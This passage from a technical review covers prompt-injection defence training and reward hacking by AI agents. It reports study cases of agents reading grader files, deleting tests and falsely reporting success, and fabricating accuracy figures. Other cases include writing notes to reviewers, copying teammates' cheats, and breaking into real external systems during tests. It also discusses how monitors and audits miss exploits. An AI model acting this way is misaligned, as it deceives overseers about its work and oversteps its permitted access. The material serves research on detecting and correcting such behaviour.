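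Training on fixed attacks has the same weakness as testing on them. When He and colleagues trained a defender only on fixed attacks, one adaptive attack method still succeeded in 50% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the undefended model, and benign utility fell from 61.9% to 44.3%. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model to produce new attacks. When rewarded only for success, it repeated whatever had worked first, so they also rewarded attacks unlike earlier ones. The full method reduced the adaptive success rate to 7.5%, with benign utility at 60.8%.

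Chen and colleagues found an even larger gap between fixed and adaptive results when they tested a model with 27 billion parameters on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools. Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 26.9% to 2.2%. An adaptive attacker allowed up to 800 attempts per case succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 63 of 80 cases (78.8%), compared with 65 (81.3%) against the undefended model. Against SecPO, the researchers' own method, the success rate was 0.0% for fixed attacks and 8.8% for adaptive ones.

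Part of the difference comes from the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, an attacker with 800 attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker learns from earlier ones. The success rate of an adaptive attack is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the attacker's method. Different budgets, models and test cases probably explain why Meta-SecAlign did so much better in the experiment by He and colleagues.

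SecPO does not use attack success as a reward. Like Meta-SecAlign, it trains on pairs of answers with a loss based on DPO. The preferred answer is the one the original model gives when nobody has tampered with the data, so refusing the task is not what training encourages. DPO's comparison between the trained model and the original normally gives both the same input. When that input contains an attack, the original model is a poor reference because it often obeys. SecPO therefore gives the original model the clean input $x_{\text{clean}}$ and the trained model the attacked one $x_{\text{inj}}$:

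$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})}$$

The strength of each update is proportional to $1/(1 + e^{m})$, where m is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's. Suppose the original model favours the proper answer by 20 units of log-probability on clean data, but favours the attacker's by 10 on attacked data, and training has since brought the model to favour the proper answer by 15 on attacked data. With β = 0.1, DPO's m is 0.1 × (15 + 10) = 2.5, so this factor is 0.08. SecPO's m is 0.1 × (15 − 20) = −0.5, so the factor is 0.62. At this point DPO has nearly stopped correcting the model, while SecPO continues until the model behaves as it would without an attack.

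Chen and colleagues also replaced the fixed attacks in the training data with stronger ones, choosing the best of 240 attempts against a smaller model during its training. On a separate test of following instructions, training on stronger attacks alone reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on the larger model from 93.7% to 60.9%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 13.3%. Utility on harmless AgentDojo tasks was 90.7%, compared with 89.7% before training.

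Chen and colleagues report that some leading commercial models still refuse too much. On AgentDyn, where an agent must act on information it retrieves, Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0% of harmless tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. The researchers attribute much of Opus 5.0's lower score to excessive refusals.

SecPO's 8.8% is seven successes in 80 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 4% to 17% for this attacker. The method also assumes the agent knows which inputs are untrusted. But the test attacks came from different search methods than the training attacks, so the result reflects more than resistance to the attacker the model trained against.

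## How agents exploit the score

An agent that can only write an answer can exploit the score only through that answer, but an agent with tools can also open the grader's files, search the web for a solution, edit the tests or leave a note for whoever reviews the work. The finished answer often looks the same regardless of how the agent produced it, so it helps to sort exploits by whether the agent acts on the task, the information, the check or the judge.

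### What the agent acts on

In some exploits, the agent stays within the task and produces work that passes but leaves out what the task was for. For example, it may return the expected answers to known tests or skip a slow step. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a small model on it and report the model's accuracy. The agent read the program that checks submissions and found that it never loads the trained model. It then submitted made-up but plausible accuracy figures with an empty model file. A reviewer can recognise this kind of exploit because repeating the work does not reproduce the result and, in this case, the log contains no training run. Special-cased code can be recognised by a test input written into the program. The padded explanations in the access-control experiment and the empty "safe" programs also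 belong in this class.

An agent can also look for information that reveals the answer. In another of Thaman's runs, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. It listed the files in the folder, found an index meant for the grader and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. The answer was correct, so no test of the output could have revealed the exploit. The log of actions does reveal it, because it shows the agent reading a file or web page outside the task's stated inputs and then answering without doing the work.

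An agent can act on the check by altering the tests or the scoring code, which Everitt and colleagues call tampering. Selena Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. In one session, an agent had to convert a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. It could not convert one of the tests, so it deleted that test and reported that it had converted the integration tests. Forbidding changes to the test files was not an option, because the task required them. But comparing the files before and after would reveal the missing test, as would a drop in the number of tests that run. Zhang found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of sessions.

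Finally, the agent can try to influence the grader with work that is persuasive but wrong, or with text written for the grader. The sign of such an exploit is text that is useful to the grader but not to the user. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, during training, began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

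A single run can combine several of these classes. R1-Zero, for example, read the checking program before it skipped the training. The classes describe only what an agent did. They don't establish whether it was reward-seeking, meaning that it acted on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's benchmark measures how often agents take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. It has four families of tasks: processing data, tracing a fault through logs, speeding up a program, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps, which an agent gets one at a time or in chains where later steps need earlier outputs. The agent has a command line, Python, access to files and 15 minutes per task, but no network connection. Some of the grader's files are in the agent's workspace, which Thaman says is common in public benchmarks.

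A grader outside the workspace recomputes the correct result, and fixed rules search the log for exploits. A run can therefore count as both correct and exploitative. Thaman tested 13 models, including these:

| Model | Correct | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
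| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero exploited far more in all four families. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploitation, but the models' entire post-training differed, so there are other possible explanations. V3's examples may have trained it not to exploit, and R1-Zero reasons at length before it acts, which gives it more chances to find a shortcut. Greater ability does not explain the gap by itself, since Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks and had an exploit rate of zero.

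The small percentages are less precise than they look. Each family has ten instances of six steps, so one exploit would be 1.7% of its single-step runs, yet Thaman reports rates as low as 0.4% for V3 in a single family. The overall difference, roughly 1 run in 170 versus 1 in 7, is much too large for this imprecision to matter.

The harder versions offer the same shortcuts but take more work to solve honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model took the shortcuts more often on these versions. Exploit rates also jumped in chains of five steps, where the agent first meets a check it cannot run itself. Thaman concludes that agents take a shortcut when it is simpler than the honest solution. If so, a low exploit rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on difficult ones.

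Thaman also protected the scoring code, moved the grader's files out of reach, randomised file names and verified each step. Together these changes cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely affected the share of correct results (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Because the changes removed opportunities to exploit, the drop does not show that the models had become less inclined to do so.

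### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all 13 models with newer ones. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking benchmark with results for 20 recent models. Each model's result is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tracker results of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

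The order near the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also has a rate of 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is too large to be explained by this kind of uncertainty.

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams share. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. This case doesn't clearly fit any of Thaman's categories.

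### Why the rates do not compare

Different audits can give very different rates of exploitation, even on a single benchmark, so we can't conclude from o3's 11.8% and Astra's 0.8% that exploitation has fallen by a factor of 15. Cybench, for example, is a set of cybersecurity exercises in which an agent must find a hidden string, called a flag. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs and cites another audit that found it in 3.4%.

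Part of the difference comes from how the rates were calculated. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 tasks. On average they passed 41.5% of the time, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes that involved cheating were therefore about 15% of all runs, but 37% of the passes. NIST calculated its rate as a share of all its logs and counted only the cases it could identify. The models also differed. NIST found four such cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

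The opportunities to exploit the score also vary between suites. Thaman's agents had no network connection, so they could not look up answers online. ImpossibleBench is a set of programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. No honest solution can pass these tests, so every pass comes from an exploit.

Researchers also disagree about how to detect exploits. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a model judge worked very well in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests added little. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, argues that both human inspection and model judges may be unreliable, and plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can detect their use. This method detects the planted shortcuts reliably, but the exploit rate it measures depends on which shortcuts the designer chose to plant.

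### Corrupted measurements

An exploit reinforces the wrong behaviour if it happens during training, and gives the developer a false picture of what the agent can do if it happens during an evaluation. NIST divides exploits during evaluations into solution contamination, where the agent finds information that reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs that programmers fixed long ago, some agents looked up or installed a newer version of the software that contained the fix.

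According to NIST, such exploits mean that the score no longer predicts how the agent will do on real problems, which have no published answer to find. They also make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that does the work as intended scores lower than one that cheats. NIST cites the company Scale AI, which saw scores fall by about 15% when it blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks. In Kouremetis's tests, cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold.

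Agents that exploit the score can mislead a developer who uses a held-out benchmark to decide when to stop training. Suppose one saved version of an agent solves 30% of the tasks honestly, while a later version solves 26% honestly and finds published answers to another 15%. The earlier version scores 30% and the later one 41%, so the developer keeps the later version even though it is worse at solving the tasks.

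NIST advises evaluators to read the transcripts of their tests, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does so for the results it publishes. But AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that this reading delays results and can, in the worst case, invalidate them. It also says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the testing organisation METR.

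### When agents see each other's exploits

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether exploits spread this way in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. The agents worked on ImpossibleBench problems, each of which had one wrong test among the tests they could see. The instructions told them not to tailor code to the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone.

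Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents with a shared record of submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated even though the record was still empty. They had been told in one sentence of the team instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, and Vaid traced the cheating to this sentence rather than to the presence of teammates. Single agents given the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

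Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some of this difference may arise because problems on which an agent has already cheated are probably easier to cheat on. Vaid avoided this bias in another experiment by planting the cheats. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1.

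Rejecting a cheat only weakly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, a model reviewed each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who saw these cheats in the record, 59 (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably apply. Agents treat an "accepted" label as permission to cheat, which is why the label has such a large effect. But the record also contains working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass, and agents can still see that code when it is labelled "rejected". Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would help.

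An honest agent's warning helped mainly if it came before the cheat was accepted. When a teammate warned the other agents about the faulty test and the rule, 20% of them cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

The effect was also fairly local. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents were given a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. They cheated in 70% of cases if their first record had shown an accepted cheat, and in 32% if it had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The models' parameters never changed, so most of the influence disappeared with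 the conversation. Training on such transcripts could make the influence permanent, though Vaid did not test this.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. But it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs. Rankings can also change between suites. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' exploits far more often than GPT-5.5. But in AISI's cybersecurity tests, Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

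### Beyond the test environment

In 2026 several models broke into outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. According to Faisal, they attacked the AI company Hugging Face and looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In these exercises, the models had to find a flag on a fictional target. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

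At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, it identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did.

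The diagnosis is based partly on experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed what they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic was assessing its own products and has engaged METR to investigate independently.

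Tasks without a proper solution seem especially risky. AISI describes an exercise that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise has a solution before they run it.

### Is it cheating if the instructions are unclear?

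Some of this behaviour may be a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request. If a person asks for certain identifiers and the folder contains a list of them, using the list is not obviously wrong. The force of this objection depends on what the researchers told their agents:

| Study | Instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thaman | Complete the task with the tools provided; nothing about shortcuts | Exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs |
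| Kouremetis, no warning | Nothing about cheating; web search allowed | 33.0% cheating |
| Kouremetis, strictest warning | A list of forbidden actions, with failure as the penalty | 8.5% cheating |
| AISI | A scope and a set of rules for each task | Every model tried to cheat in some runs |
| Vaid | Do not tailor code to the tests; stop if the task is impossible | 7% alone, 94% after an accepted cheat |
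| Anthropic's incidents | There is no internet access; nothing about which systems are in scope | Attacks on real systems |

The objection is strongest for exploits that use leaked information. Nobody told o3 that the index file was off limits, and Thaman attributes 24% of all exploits to such leaks. The objection doesn't apply to R1-Zero's invented accuracy figures, because no reading of the instructions would permit them. Still, many models seemed to treat their exploits as acceptable. Where Thaman could read a model's reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, typically that the shortcut was a sensible way to save effort.

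Kouremetis's agents were initially free to search the web, so it is debatable whether finding a solution there was cheating. The strictest warning reduced cheating by about three quarters, so ambiguity could explain at most roughly that share. It may explain less, because the threat of failure may also have deterred models that already understood the intention. Some cheating moved from web searches to probing the test infrastructure, and four models cheated more under a warning than without one.

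Ambiguity explains much less in Vaid's experiments, because the rule was explicit. But the agents did get mixed signals, since the instructions forbade what the record marked as accepted. When Vaid added a note that the test was known to be wrong, GPT-4.1's rate of copying the cheat fell from 86% to 44%, which suggests that some agents had treated the wrong test as part of the specification. The same note reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's rate only from 95% to 81%.

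AISI also allows that some cheating may come from real misunderstanding. When it asked models about their own cheating, they called it wrong less than half the time. But it also found runs in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) likewise notes that agents sometimes ignore an instruction they mention in their own reasoning.

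NIST argues that what the model understood does not matter for measurement. If the agent reached the answer in a way the evaluator did not intend, the score does not measure what it should. The model's intent does not affect a training update either. Ambiguity matters more for choosing a remedy, because a developer can easily fix an unclear prompt. After its incidents, Anthropic advised testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A configuration error can make the claim false, and a model that believes it may then mistake a real system for a simulated one.

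## Detecting and correcting exploitation during training

With a pass/fail verifier, the average reward a developer sees at each training step is the share of attempts that pass, whether or not they are correct. Suppose this share rises from 50% to 70% over a run, while the share of passing attempts that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. Correct passing attempts then fall from 45% of all attempts (0.5 × 0.9) to 42% (0.7 × 0.6). If the share of passing attempts that are wrong had stayed at 10%, correct passing attempts would have risen to 63%, and the reward curve would have looked the same.

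### When accepted errors grow

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the conditions under which this happens. They divide attempts into correct work, accepted errors and rejected work, and assume that the verifier accepts all correct work. Let p be the share of attempts that pass and q the error share, meaning the share of passing attempts that are wrong. Correct work then makes up p(1 − q) of all attempts. The analysis treats training as a smooth process that always moves the policy in the direction that raises p fastest. With $\dot p$ and $\dot q$ as the rates of change, correct work declines whenever

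$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

The right side is the correct work gained because more attempts pass, and the left side is the correct work lost because more of the passing attempts are wrong. In the example, the pass rate p averages 0.6, and q, the share of passing attempts that are wrong, averages 0.25. The gain is (1 − 0.25) × 20 = 15 percentage points and the loss is 0.6 × 30 = 18, so correct work falls by 3 points.

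The error share itself may rise or fall. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct work, accepted errors and rejected work, so that each one points in the direction that makes its kind of work more likely. The error share grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with the error share because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are. They call the other term leakage, which is positive when changes that favour correct work over rejected work also favour accepted errors over correct work. For example, if most rejected programs crash, training favours programs that don't crash, and a program that returns memorised answers may crash even less often than a real solution.

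In the simplest case, a task has one answer of each kind and each answer has its own parameter. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the error share grows only if the accepted error is already more common than the correct answer. A language model's outputs share parameters, so its error share may start to grow when the accepted error is much rarer or much more common than that.

Moya and colleagues tested this in a simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each. At the start, two thirds of the attempts passed and 30% of those were wrong. The runs below differed only in the features of the rejected answers:

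| Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | Sum | Correct work during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.2 | +2.2 | Falls after a brief rise |
| −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rises, then falls |
| −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rises throughout |

All three runs began with the same reward and the same error share, so even exact measurements of both would not have let a developer predict which run would go wrong.

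### What the training record cannot reveal

To check either condition, the developer must know which passing attempts are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that the developer cannot learn this from the training record, even if it includes every prompt, attempt, score, gradient and parameter.

Suppose two developers train the same model to sort dates, using the same tests and the same random choices. All the test dates fall within one year, so a program that ignores the year passes. That program is correct for the first developer, whose app handles only one year at a time, but wrong for the second, whose app handles several. The two training runs are identical because training depends on the tests and not on what either developer wants. A monitor that uses only the training record must therefore flag both runs or neither, and it will be wrong about one of them. Its detection rate equals its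 false-alarm rate.

Even when developers know that some accepted work is wrong, a method that relies only on the training record cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct work. Suppose two developers have the same training record, and their tests accept both programs that read 03/04 as 3 April and programs that read it as 4 March. The first reading is right for the developer with British users, and the second is right for the developer with American users. A change to training that makes one reading rarer would reduce errors for one developer and correct work for the other. KL penalties have the same limitation because they restrict how far the policy moves but do not ensure that it moves towards correct work.

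The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible goal, but it does not imply that monitors fail in practice. A reviewer who knows that the app must handle several years has information that isn't in the tests, and a language model used as a monitor was trained on data that contains much about what people usually want from software. If a monitor has no such information, collecting more scores from the same verifier will not help.

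### Correcting the update with audits

An audit establishes whether an accepted attempt is correct. Suppose the developer in the opening example audits 100 accepted attempts from the start of the run and 100 from the end, and finds 10 errors in the first sample and 40 in the second. The 95% confidence intervals are about 5% to 18% and 30% to 50%, so the error share has clearly grown. Showing that correct work has fallen by 3 percentage points would take about 600 audits of each version.

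Moya and colleagues also use audits to change the training update. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of accepted errors. The obvious correction is to subtract a multiple of h from each update. But correct work and accepted errors share parameters, so this may make both rarer. The researchers therefore first remove the part of h that lies along g:

$$\text{update} = g - \lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

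If g points east and h points north-east, subtracting h pushes the policy south-west and slows the growth in acceptance. Subtracting only the northward part of h pushes the policy south, which has no immediate effect on acceptance, so any reduction in accepted errors comes with an equal increase in correct work.

The developer can estimate h by auditing a random sample of accepted attempts. If each accepted attempt has a one in four chance of being audited, each error found counts as four. The estimate is right on average, but noisier than it would be if every accepted attempt were audited.

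The correction reduces accepted errors only if it is stronger than the pressure from the verifier's rewards. Under further assumptions, the error share after training time t satisfies

$$q(t) \le b + \left(q(0) - b\right)e^{-\lambda\kappa t}, \qquad b = \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}$$

where D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors and κ is a lower limit on how effective the correction is. If the error share starts at 40% and b is 0.05, the bound falls from 40% towards 5%, but no further. The proof assumes exact gradients, correct audit labels and audits that cover every kind of accepted error that the policy produces.

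The researchers tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The task was to replace six digits according to a rule, which gives a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose other digits were not all right, so copying it produced an accepted error. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from examples of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds, with five runs per method:

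| Method | Accepted attempts audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Full correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Full correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Subtracting h without adjustment | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Subtracting h without adjustment | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Under GRPO alone, the acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4% as the model almost stopped giving correct answers. Both corrections reversed this in every run. Removing the part of h along g made no clear difference to the final result but sped up learning. After five rounds with full audits, 85.0% of answers were correct with this step and 65.6% without it.

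The experiment's conditions favoured audits, because the exploit was always the same and a program supplied perfect labels at no cost. A developer with such a program could have used it as the reward. When a quarter of accepted answers were audited, the full correction needed an average of 72 audits per run of 320 attempts. Auditing the same fraction of accepted answers in a run of 50,000 attempts, half of which pass, would take more than 6,000 audits.

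### Cheaper signs of exploitation

Since audits are expensive, developers also use held-out measures, such as extra tests or a stronger judge. These provide information that the verifier doesn't, but they are sometimes wrong too. In Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites, a developer who treated every failure on the extra tests as an exploit would have overestimated exploitation by a factor of about two. The check that Mahmoud and colleagues proposed needs no second judge, but it misses the same problems as the rubric.

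*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) describes a test that changes an attempt in controlled ways and compares the scores. Some changes affect only the attempt's form, such as an answer's formatting, while others affect its content. A separate check confirms that the changes had the intended effect on meaning. If removing the headings lowers an answer's score but removing a key fact hardly changes it, the policy is probably earning reward for the headings. For agents in simulated physical environments, the test looks for scores that depend on bugs in the physics.

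The researchers compared the test's verdicts with human labels:

| Setting | Labelled cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in 15 environments | 2,156 | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models on 4 tasks | 1,200 | 74.2% | 78.6% |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that were real exploits, and recall is the share of real exploits that the test flagged. Precision depends on how common exploitation is. If 20% of 1,000 language-model cases were exploits, the test would find about 157 of the 200 exploits and raise about 55 false alarms. If only 2% were exploits, as might be true early in training, it would find about 16 of the 20 and raise about 67 false alarms, for a precision of only 19%. The test is therefore better suited to tracking a trend across many attempts than to deciding whether a particular attempt is an exploit.

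Akter and colleagues also used the results to adjust training. This reduced hacking by 54.6% in the reinforcement learning environments, and people preferred the language models' answers 8.3 percentage points more often. They could track the correlation between the proxy and the true score the same way in both settings, but had to design the changes to form and content separately for each.

### Forecasting hacking before it is frequent

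A policy may learn what its tests fail to check before it starts exploiting the gap often. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, or PRIME, tried to detect this stage. They used GRPO to train several models, including a 14-billion-parameter coding model, on programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete test suite that a program could exploit in three known ways: returning an object that counts as equal to anything, exiting early, or changing the test configuration. They measured correctness with a complete test suite that was not used in training. They counted an attempt as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete suite and less than 10% on the complete one.

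At each checkpoint, the model was given the same finished solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the task. Two other language models rated the replies from 0 to 5, and their average ratings matched human labels on 92% of the examples people checked. The PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which all three of the model's replies are rated at least 4.

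In the main experiment, the signs appeared in this order:

| Sign | Training step |
|---|---|
| Assesses whether a solution is correct | 27 |
| Predicts what the tests accept | 47 |
| Explains how to exploit the tests | 103 |
| PRIME score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| Hacking reaches a sustained 25% of attempts | 164 |

The PRIME score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate could. Among checkpoints where under 5% of attempts were hacks, the hack rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with low PRIME scores and 37% for those with high scores. Reading the model's written reasoning was less informative, because it omitted about a third of the exploit reasoning that direct questions brought out.

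The researchers also trained probes (simple measurements of a model's internal activations) to predict the ratings. The probes ranked a randomly chosen high-rated example above a low-rated one 86% of the time for judging correctness, 90% for predicting the tests' verdict and 85% for exploit reasoning, compared with 50% for random guessing. They detected each ability a few steps earlier than the questions did.

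The 40-step warning has limited practical use. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so a developer would not have known in advance to use it. The share of work that passed the complete tests had already peaked at 49% near step 100, and eventually fell to 12%. A developer who ran those tests regularly might have noticed a problem before the PRIME score crossed its threshold. The method also needs a collection of known hacks, and a new kind of exploit might not resemble them.

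A high PRIME score means that a model can recognise and explain an exploit, as a good code reviewer can, but not necessarily that it uses the exploit. At about step 180, the researchers switched a copy of the model to rewards from the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed at about 0.73, so a developer relying on the score alone would have had a false alarm.

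But hacking returned quickly when the researchers put the model back on the incomplete tests after 80 steps on the complete ones. It reached 25% again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. When they blocked two of the three exploits, the model switched to the third, which then accounted for between 49% and 61% of its attempts. Removing the activation patterns that the probes had identified lowered the hack rate by 26 points, while coding accuracy with no evaluator involved fell only from 61% to 59%. The removal also caused more ordinary test failures, so Beigi and colleagues do not present it as a fix without drawbacks.

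The research group EleutherAI has tried to estimate how often a model would use an exploit while the exploit is still too rare to observe. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on known exploits, then uses the copy's reasoning to prompt the original. It estimates the natural rate using importance sampling, a statistical method that samples rare events more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Early in training, these estimates were too low by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate at that stage is not good evidence that the true rate is low.

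### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

Once a monitor has flagged an attempt, the developer can penalise it or discard it, which researchers call screening. In the earlier example of sorting dates, one attempt was correct, one returned memorised answers and two failed. If the monitor flags the memorised answers and the penalty equals the reward for passing, GRPO computes these advantages:

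| Attempt | No intervention | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Memorised answers | +1 | −0.58 | Not used |
| Each failed attempt | −1 | −0.58 | −0.71 |

Penalising attempts that the monitor flags makes the exploit less likely, while screening them out only keeps them from affecting the update. But a penalty does more harm when the monitor flags a correct attempt by mistake, because it trains the policy to avoid correct work instead of just wasting the attempt, as screening would.

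*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of interventions against reward hacking, compared the two methods. It trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but not that the model could replace this function with its own. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit this loophole in 0.09% of attempts. After 200 training steps without an intervention, it exploited the loophole in about 79% of attempts. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the test function anyway.

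The benchmark used several monitors, with three runs for each combination of monitor and intervention:

| Monitor | Approximate accuracy during training | Result with a penalty | Result with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Probe on the model's activations | 80% | 0% hacking | One of three runs learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 50% | No run above 20% hacking | Two of three runs learned to hack |

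With exact labels, models trained with either intervention also programmed better than models trained in an environment without the loophole. The benchmark results do not explain why. Models may also develop some behaviour similar to hacking when there is no loophole, which makes their solutions worse.

Even perfect screening allowed a little hacking. The monitor did not flag attempts that replaced the test function but also solved the problem, so training continued to reward them. Replacing the function became more common, and it sometimes occurred in attempts that did not solve the problem.

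The judge's result with a penalty is surprising, because it classified only about half of the attempts correctly. But it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. Because of these false alarms, the models trained with the judge learned much less about programming than those trained with exact labels or the probe. Earlier testing had not predicted how badly the judge would do, since it had identified hacks with 67% accuracy on held-out examples.

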